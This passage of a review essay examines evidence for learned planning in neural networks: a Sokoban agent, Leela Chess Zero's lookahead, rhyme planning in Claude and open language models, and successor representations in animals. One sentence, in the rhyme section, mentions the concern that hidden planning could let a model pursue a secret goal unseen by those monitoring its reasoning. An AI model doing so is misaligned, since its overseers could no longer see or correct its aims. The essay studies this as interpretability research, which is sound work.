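They then tried this on cases from 512 puzzles in which part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for moves coming up soon. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the channels for upcoming moves also use negative values for other purposes, such as choosing between routes. The result for distant moves is much better evidence of evaluation than a series of pictures, because it links the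 removal of a route to a signal that the route can't work.

When two routes require different moves from the same square, their channels suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. The researchers demonstrated this in a puzzle with two equally good routes. The network normally settled on one within a couple of steps, but when they removed the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had not found this kind of competition between plans.

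The network tends to pick the route that connects first rather than comparing the routes' lengths. In another puzzle, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. It chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but the shorter route when the longer one needed three more and the shorter one two. In normal play, the first route to connect is usually the shortest, so an observer who watched only the agent's moves might conclude that it compares lengths.

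The agent also depends on its stored routes. The researchers erased the information that selected channels carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 route channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 route channels, to match the size of the other group, lowered it by 41.3%.

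Editing the channels directly also worked better than steering with probes. Editing box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Editing agent channels changed it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes relying partly on channels that only correlate with the route.

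They found similar weights in four other DRC networks they trained separately. They still can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a small, irrelevant change to the board sometimes changes its route. The DRC's grid makes it unusually easy to spread a route from square to square, so a network with a different design might solve the same puzzles differently.

### A chess network that looks two turns ahead

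Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network receives a single position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass. Unlike the DRC, it carries nothing over to the next turn. If it encodes a later move, this may help it choose its present move, but it can't be an intention that the network will carry out on a later turn.

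The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it keeps separate activations for each of the chessboard's 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that it stores information about a future move on the square where the piece will land.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. They selected 22,500 puzzles with at least three moves and a single best line of play. They chose only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not, which made simple rules of thumb less likely to be enough.

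They tested the hypothesis with activation patching. First they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original. They measured the effect by the drop in the log odds of the correct move, where

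log odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

and p is the probability that Leela assigns to that move.

In the tenth layer, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, 61 squares remained in each puzzle. Patching the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This was a demanding comparison because it used the strongest remaining square each time.

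### How the third move reaches the first

For the third move to affect the first, information has to travel between their squares. In a transformer, attention heads move this information. Each head has a table of weights that determines how much every square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues found a head in the twelfth layer that often passes information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first.

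They set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the head is probably not the only connection between the two moves.

Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece could move between. If Leela computes what a rook on h4 would attack, it might use the rook heads. The researchers therefore blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would make that move. They left open the connection that represents the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This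 suggests that Leela uses the consequences of the third move as well as the move itself.

A probe could also identify the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. It reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so it did not simply compute the answer from the board.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela's choice depends on information about a later move, at least in difficult tactical positions. They are weaker evidence about chess in general. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were smaller in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also examined only the best line in each puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines.

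### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still higher than on an untrained network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move also affected Leela's choice in most types of longer puzzle.

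The effects depended heavily on how the moves were arranged. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move had landed. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. No single head stood out when all three moves landed on different squares. The same arrangement tended to have the same effect whether it occurred at the first, third or fifth move.

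Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela has learned a general mechanism and reuses it at different distances. That is plausible, but a network that recognizes familiar tactical patterns would also respond to particular arrangements of squares. For example, Leela might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a rook can reach the h-file. It would then need information about h4 to recognize the pattern, even without working through the moves in order. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether Leela plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

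In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, Leela gave each move a probability of about one half. When Cruz patched the landing square of the third move in one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Its decision therefore depends on future moves in more than one line.

This does not require Leela to compare the two futures directly. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that makes one line less attractive raises the probability of the other. Leela could evaluate each line separately, and the final step of its computation would then determine the choice. Cruz also observed that the attention head carried information for each line separately.

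### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped partway. They removed the contributions of all layers after a certain point and passed the result to the part of the network that selects moves. In some puzzles, which they call "forgotten", stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the correct move, but the complete network chose another.

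They used the criteria of Jenner and colleagues, but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones, and found 8,648. They also required Leela to find the rest of the winning line once given the correct first move. About 46% of the lines ended in checkmate. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose.

Perhaps lookahead had failed in these puzzles and an earlier layer had found the correct move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests:

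- Patching: the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect on the correct move, although somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles.
- Ablation: zeroing the single attention weight lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles, as it had in solved ones.
- Probing: probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

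They also looked at forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed lookahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they zeroed the attention weight, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In at least those cases, lookahead had helped rank the correct move first before the final layer replaced it.

The correct move was usually forceful. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and most of the correct moves gave check or captured a piece. In 68% of the puzzles, Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favor safe play. Using the formulas for king safety and threats in Stockfish 8, an older chess program, they found that the early and middle layers favored moves that threatened the opponent, while the later layers put increasing weight on safety.

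They then steered the network against this preference. The most effective intervention, applied one layer before the end, weakened Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, about 6,200. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

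This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that the steering worked only by letting Leela play solutions it had already found. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Sacrifices and attacks are often the right moves in chess puzzles, so steering toward aggression can improve the score even where lookahead hasn't found the answer. The steering was also large, at half the average size of the activations in that layer. Sandmann and colleagues do not claim to know how the network implements its preference for safety.

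Leela's wrong answers on the forgotten puzzles count as errors even by the standard of its training, which rewards it for matching the results of a search rather than for solving puzzles. When the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average, so training on these positions would have favored the correct answer. Leela probably learned its caution from ordinary games, where it is often sensible. The final layer does improve Leela's play overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2,268, while the version without the last layer was rated 1,670.

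### What success and failure reveal

The internal tests show that Leela can often look ahead in the forgotten puzzles, though someone who saw only its moves would reasonably conclude that it can't. Some of these puzzles are checkmates in two turns, which a player who looks ahead even a little should find.

Forgotten puzzles are also fairly common among Leela's failures. Leela failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles in the general set, and the recovery rates that Sandmann and colleagues report imply that about 450 of these, or roughly 40%, were forgotten puzzles. An earlier layer may have found some of the answers by chance or with a simple rule, so lookahead probably produced the answer in less than 40% of the failures. Still, a wrong move is much weaker evidence against lookahead than it appears.

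Taufeeque and colleagues gave the Sokoban network zigzag puzzles much larger than the boards it had trained on. It solved them up to a size of 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, even with extra time. The activations that represent a route faded as the route grew longer. When the researchers made the weights that maintain and extend routes 20% stronger, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. It already had a working procedure for building routes, but the signal was too weak to complete the longer ones.

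A network's failure would be better evidence against lookahead if probes also could not find the later moves and patching their squares had no effect on the network's choice. There would then be little support for the claim that the network had a hidden solution. Even so, it might represent the future in a form that the tests did not cover. Jenner and colleagues could find the third move because they guessed correctly that Leela stores it on the square where the piece lands.

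A network can find the right move without looking ahead, so a better score may be weak evidence of lookahead. The steered version of Leela solved more puzzles after researchers made it less cautious, though nothing in the intervention was designed to improve its lookahead. Testing whether a network benefits from extra computation time is more specific, because a fixed rule of thumb should not benefit, but a network could also use that time to analyze the current board.

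Lookahead can affect a network's output without deciding the move, so researchers can misread internal evidence if they assume that it must either control the output or do nothing. In one forgotten puzzle, Leela gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8% and played something else. When Sandmann and colleagues zeroed the single attention weight that links the third move to the first, the probability fell to 1.0%. The future move was therefore supporting the correct move, even though Leela didn't play it.

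## Do language models compose a line toward a rhyme they have already chosen?

A rhyming couplet has stricter rules than ordinary writing, though not quite as strict as those of chess. The first line determines the sound that should end the second, and several words come before that ending, so researchers can test whether changing the ending also changes those words.

Suppose the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have arrived at "rabbit" in two ways:

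- Improvisation: the model writes "His hunger was like a starving" because it makes sense, and picks a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.
- Planning: the model picks "rabbit" by the end of the first line and writes "like a starving" because it leads there.

An improvising model also needs the rhyme sound, which it can look up in the first line at any point, so finding the sound in the model's activations at the line break doesn't favor either account. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. First, an internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin active at "Texas" may well cause the model to write "Austin" later. But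 it probably doesn't cause "is", which the model could predict without knowing the capital, so it would meet only the first condition.

Safety researchers worry about hidden planning because it could let a model work toward a secret goal without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning.

### A rabbit at the line break

In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey tested the carrot couplet on the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The new line also dropped the comparison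 with "like a", so the middle of the line had changed to suit the new ending.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) singles out another of the team's experiments as the clearest evidence for planning. At each token of the prompt in turn, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green". The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting a planned word made Haiku end its line with that word 70% of the time.

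In the published examples, Haiku meets both conditions. Suppressing "rabbit" is more informative than injecting "green", because it removes a word that Haiku represented on its own. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so injecting it shows that Haiku can write toward a word someone else has chosen, which is not quite the same as choosing one. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some, or Haiku may not always plan. Researchers outside Anthropic can't check, because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

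In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published what appears to be the newest rhyme test on a frontier model, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6. They had trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description, and rewarded the pair when the reconstruction matched the original. The description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

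Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a short account of this work, presents such descriptions as showing that Claude plans its rhymes. But describing an activation is a form of decoding, and as *Before the Choice* (2026) notes, a decoder may work out a property itself rather than read it from the activation. If the activation encoded only the idea of a carrot and the need for a rhyme with "grab it", a language model describing it might well infer "rabbit".

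Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to Opus's activations at the line break only. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and the steering succeeded roughly half the time. One steered line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

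This is good evidence that information at the line break can determine the ending in a newer model, but weaker evidence for the second condition. The phrase "like a" suits a mouse as well as a rabbit, and some of the steered lines were clumsy; one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer or extend over several tokens, or that their method may have reconstructed it imperfectly. The intervention also involved only one couplet.

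### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen first tested a much shorter plan. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). All five did well when the right article was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

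The smaller models failed even though they had the answer. In a similar task, the model had to write how many dogs were left. Smaller models often calculated the number correctly but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

When the models wrote "an" correctly, features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were usually active before the article. The models became less likely to write "an" when Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero. In examples the models had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on examples that required "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, because a model then needs to look ahead only when the noun requires "an".

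Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature simply pushes the output toward "an" because the two words often occur together. When they froze all the other features, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly, the effects became much weaker. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word split across two tokens. This explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models also used the upcoming number to choose the verb.

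These experiments provide good evidence for both conditions, but over the shortest possible distance. The noun comes immediately after the word it influences.

Maar and colleagues report the same effect in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions with a one-noun answer and, at the question mark, steered the models from one noun to another. When they steered from "elephant" to "whale", for example, the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often.

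The two studies measured different things, so the results don't conflict. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often a model chose the right article unaided, whereas Maar and colleagues measured whether steering changed how often it wrote each article. Maar and colleagues also selected questions that small models could answer. Their result is somewhat weaker evidence of planning because their steering vector contained everything that differed on average between questions about elephants and questions about whales. The vector could have included a direct push toward "a" as well as a representation of the whale.

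### Does the middle of the line suit the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen then gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. In the larger models, the features suggested the following process:

1. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active.
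3. These make the model look back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.
4. The sound then raises the probability of words that rhyme.

This is close to improvisation, although the model retrieves the sound shortly before using it. To test for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added those of another rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial for models that rhyme only 60% of the time without the intervention, and it meets the first condition.

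The second condition is that the words before the rhyme suit the new rhyme better than the old one. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model complete each line while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from the original lines and the steered ones. When they stopped steering, it completed most of the steered lines with the original rhyme. Steering had changed the wording of the lines, but apparently not to suit the new rhyme.

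Some couplets did show planning over a few words. The largest model sometimes had a feature that promoted "night" before it wrote "in the night", but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into the openings of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote phrases that led up to the promoted word, such as "had a recurring dream". This happened more often in larger models, but it depended on how strongly the features were injected.

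Maar and colleagues used a test that was better at detecting preparation. They also removed the last word of the second line, but they deleted the first line too before letting the model finish. The model then had no reason to rhyme, so if it still produced the original rhyme word, the remaining words must have led to it. In an invented example, "The stars came out to fill the" leads naturally to "night", whereas "She bought a small and shiny" could end in almost anything.

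In all 23 models, the original rhyme came back more often than chance would explain. Maar and colleagues then steered the models toward other rhymes with the vector

v = 1.5 · (ā_new − ā_old)

Here ā_new is the average activation at the end of first lines with the new rhyme, and ā_old the average for the old rhyme. The researchers added v at only one token. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally described the house as "enduring every trick". When steered toward rhymes with "pain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain" instead.

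This is much better evidence that the models prepare for a rhyme. It also suggests why Hanna and Ameisen found so little evidence of it. Their models still had the first line in context and were strongly steered, and a model that rhymes well can end almost any unfinished line with a rhyme. The words before the rhyme then make little difference. When the first line is removed, the model can predict the rhyme only from those words.

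The test does not show how early the preparation begins, since a model could write most of the line freely and arrange only the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that bring the rhyme into the second line. Copying only these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads drew on the end of the first line at every word of the second, but usually affected the output only near the end of the second line. In one couplet by Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the most likely second word from "it" to "all", although the overall probabilities had barely changed by that point.

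Subject matter could account for part of the result. First lines that end in "light" or "night" may tend to be about similar things, so the average difference between rhymes could also change what the second line is about. A line about the evening sky is more likely to end in "light" even without planning.

### A rhyme that is present but unused

In most of these experiments, Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line, which worked in all 23 models. Steering at the line break, where the Anthropic team had found Haiku's plan, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

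Changing the activations at "brick" to resemble those at "pain" is much like changing the word in the prompt. An improvising model that looks back for the rhyme sound would also end its line to match the new word. If changing the activations at the line break has the same effect, the model must at least have moved the rhyme information forward and be reading it from there.

Ma and Rui compared the two positions with both probes and patching. Their probes could predict the rhyming word better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. This advantage was clear in the largest Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models. For patching, they used five pairs of couplets whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the second line took on the donor's rhyme. When they replaced every layer at once, the results were as follows:

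| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break one layer at a time had its greatest effect in Gemma-3-27B at layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of lines. Because the test used only five pairs of prompts, the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was near zero at every layer. Steering showed the same pattern with much more data. It changed the rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines at the most effective layers of Gemma-3-27B, and had no clear effect at the line break in the other two models.

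The probes therefore decoded the rhyme at the line break in Qwen and Llama, but the models did not use it from that position. In control runs, replacing the last word's activations with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the donor's rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Replacing what these heads passed along changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the layer where that worked best. Doing the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen heads had no effect.

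Gemma can get the rhyme from either the line break or the last word. Maar and colleagues blocked the model from using one or both of these when it generated later words. It rhymed poorly when they blocked both, but still did well when they blocked only one. Its lines led most reliably to the rhyme when both were available.

Ma and Rui checked only whether the last word rhymed, so their patching bears on the first condition. The best evidence for the second comes from Maar and colleagues, who found that steering at the line break in Gemma 3 27B changed the preceding words about as effectively as steering at the last word. Gemma 3 27B is therefore the strongest case among the open models for something like what the Anthropic team described in Haiku. But the researchers mostly steered a rhyme sound, which the first line had already supplied. A model can keep "-ight" at the line break and write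 toward it without having chosen between "night" and "light".

### Small models and the next word

Jacopin looked for a planning site like Haiku's in four much smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The most direct test used patching on one of them, Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme, then copied the line break's activations at every layer from one poem to the other. The fourth line took the rhyme of the poem the activations came from in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. A difference this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and even if the difference is real, it amounts to less than 1% of cases.

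Gemma 2 2B rhymed with the third line in only 28% of the unpatched poems, so patching could not have changed most of them. Still, if the line break had controlled the rhymes that the model did produce, many more than 11 lines should have switched. The activations copied from one poem to the other did differ slightly, so the line break contained some information about the last word, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

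Jacopin also steered the models with transcoder features. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" at the line break made the model start the new line with that word in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme. The feature made the model write the word immediately, but its effect did not last until the end of the line.

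The experiment also shows how easily a rhyme count can mislead. "Around" belongs to the rhyme group that Jacopin was steering toward, so a line that repeated the word at the end counted as a success. The number of successes among 720 lines depended heavily on which lines Jacopin included:

| Lines counted | No steering | Steering at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| All lines that end in the new rhyme group | 21 | 38 |
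| Excluding those that end in "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Only those without "around" anywhere | 17 | 0 |

The first row suggests a modest effect. The second row, which is the fairest comparison, suggests no effect beyond what chance could explain. Jacopin reads the stricter counts as a sign that steering removes rhymes the model would otherwise have produced. That reading is too strong for the last row, because only 17 of the steered lines lacked the word "around", so almost none could qualify.

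Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the same small model with a different method. They count a feature as planning only if it points toward a future word and if suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the future word from the output. A version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met all the requirements. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write that word, and they seem to have combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of a compulsion.

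Their method may have missed a plan, because the features they examined only had to reproduce 60% of each prediction and a plan could lie in the remainder. But the result agrees with Jacopin's patching, which did not depend on features.

The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python code refers to with the number 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left the rule out. This is consistent with planning, but the evidence is limited because suppressing any feature that supported the comma would also have prevented the "1", which has no place in the code once the bracket is closed. In other tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning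 and improvising from one token to the next.

### Why the experiments disagree

Model size explains some of the pattern. Hanna and Ameisen saw both kinds of planning improve between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and the line break affected the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in the three smaller Gemma-3 models. Jacopin's negative results may therefore apply only to small models. But size can't explain everything, because the line break had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and it affected the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Gemma-3-12B.

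Some other feature of the Gemma models or their training probably matters too, but Ma and Rui don't know which. Gemma visibly differs in treating the comma and the line break as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them. This can't be a sufficient explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the line break. Training after the initial stage may contribute. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions, and Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B did worse than the tuned one mainly on programming tasks that involved planning.

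Researchers also find features in different ways. The Anthropic team started from "rabbit" in the finished line and traced its causes backward, which can reveal a feature that matters several words before the rhyme. Jacopin had no tools to do this with the available transcoders, and instead searched for features that push the output toward rhyming words. This search favors features that make the model write a word immediately, as "around" did. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several laboratories reviewed attempts to repeat Anthropic's method on open models. They described the mechanisms found in small models as often less "exciting" than Haiku's, and noted that unexplained activity often prevented researchers from tracing a mechanism at all. Poor features could therefore explain why steering failed in Jacopin's experiments, but not why patching failed, since patching copies everything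 at the line break whether or not anyone has identified it.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies intervene at different positions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "universal", but the steering that works in all their models acts on the word that sets the rhyme. At the line break, most of their models show little or no effect, which is consistent with the results of Ma and Rui and of Jacopin. An earlier paper by Jacopin (2026) reported that Haiku's pattern, in which steering works at only one position, also appears in small models, but in those models the position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word. Jacopin's later experiments showed that random features also have their greatest effect at that position, though a far smaller one. An intervention there can change the rhyme even if the model has planned nothing.

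Finally, the experiments use different standards of success. Ma and Rui counted a line as a success if it ended in the donor's rhyme, which a model could achieve by improvising with a different sound. The Anthropic team injected a particular word and checked whether the line ended with it, which comes closer to testing whether the model has already chosen a word. But a line that ended in "green" would count as a success even if the words before it were awkward. Maar and colleagues applied a more demanding test to rhyme sounds. They removed the first line and checked whether the remaining words led to the new ending by themselves.

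## When does using a represented future count as planning?

Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme sound at the line break and uses it to write the next line, so it makes causal use of a represented future. This may not be planning, because a system can act on a represented future in simpler ways. To plan, a system must also form possible courses of action and evaluate their predicted consequences.

### Settled intentions and cached policies

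A rat that chose the left arm while still in the start box is only carrying out that choice when it reaches the junction. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* builds this difference between choosing and carrying out a choice into a two-level model. One level holds the plan, such as going to place A, and the other holds the motor commands that get the animal there. Activity in the plan level can control every movement long after the animal has made its choice.

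To find out whether the rat planned, a researcher would have to study the moment when it formed the intention, but there may have been no such moment. For instance, the Anthropic team injected the ending "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the model never chose it.

A cached policy is a stored rule about what to do in each situation, which the animal or network has learned from what worked before. Many learning systems store values instead, meaning estimates of how much reward tends to follow each state. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward R, the system updates the value V of s:

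V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The stored value doesn't record where the reward comes from or how to reach it. According to *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025), retrieving such a prediction takes little computation, but it may have to be relearned from experience if the task changes.

### A stored map of where the rat usually goes

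A successor representation is harder to distinguish from planning, because it does contain predictions about particular places. For each state, it stores how often the animal can expect to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* derives it by adding up the chances of reaching each state in one step, two steps and so on:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

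T contains the probability of moving from one state to another in one step, and I is the identity matrix, which counts the starting state. If r lists the reward in each state, the values are V = Mr.

Suppose a maze has three rooms in a row. One-way doors lead from room A to room B and from B to room C, where the rat finds 10 drops of milk and the trial ends. Outside the entrance is a dish with 4 drops. On each trial, the rat can drink from the dish or enter the maze at A. With γ = 0.9, M is as follows:

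| Starting room | Expected visits to A | Expected visits to B | Expected visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Entering the maze is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 drops, so the rat ignores the dish.

The experimenter then puts the rat directly into room C, where it finds only 2 drops. This changes r but not M. Entering is now worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and on the next trial the rat chooses the dish, although it hasn't walked the route since the change.

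The experimenter then restores the 10 drops, locks the door between B and C, and puts the rat into room B. The rat discovers that B no longer leads anywhere, so the row for B becomes (0, 1, 0). But the row for A still contains 0.81 predicted visits to C. The rat now values room B at zero and room A at 8.1, even though A leads only to B, so it enters the maze. A rat with a full model would record the locked door in T and recalculate the row for A as (1, 0.9, 0). It would then value entering at zero and choose the dish.

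| What the rat stores | Value of entering at first | After the milk is reduced | After the door is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Successor matrix | 8.1 | 1.62 | 8.1 |
| One-step model, used at each choice | 8.1 | 1.62 | 0 |

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated larger versions of both tests, based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats. In the latent learning test, the simulated agent explored a maze without reward, then was placed at one location and learned that it contained a reward. An agent with a stored successor matrix could immediately take the shortest route there from the start. In the detour test, the agent learned about a barrier only from the square next to it, and when returned to the start, it still headed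 for the barrier. The researchers found no parameter settings that allowed it to pass the detour test.

This limits what we can learn by changing a reward. The feeding test described earlier can distinguish a planning rat from one that alternates by habit, but a rat with a successor matrix would also avoid the arm whose food it no longer wanted. The two-step task has the same weakness because its reward probabilities change while its transition probabilities stay fixed.

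Decoding wouldn't show whether the rat is planning either. Russek and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex or the hippocampus might hold the successor representation. A decoder could then read room C from the brain of a rat in room A, and changing that representation would change the rat's choice. The rat would be using a prediction about the future, but the prediction would still be a stored average of earlier trips.

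A successor matrix can fail even when the reward changes. The matrix depends on the animal's past behavior, so it gives little weight to places that the animal could reach but seldom visited. If the milk moves to such a place, the animal may undervalue the route there.

### Do people store successor representations?

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how researchers have adapted the two tests for people. Participants first learn two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. In an invented version, 1–3–5 leads to $10 and 2–4–6 leads to $1. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes:

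- Changed rewards: 3–5 now leads to $1 and 4–6 to $10.
- Changed transitions: 3 is now followed by 6 and $1, and 4 by 5 and $10.

Finally, participants choose between images 1 and 2, which they haven't seen since the change. They should now prefer image 2 in both cases. A successor matrix gives the right answer only after the first change, because its row for image 1 still predicts image 5 after the second.

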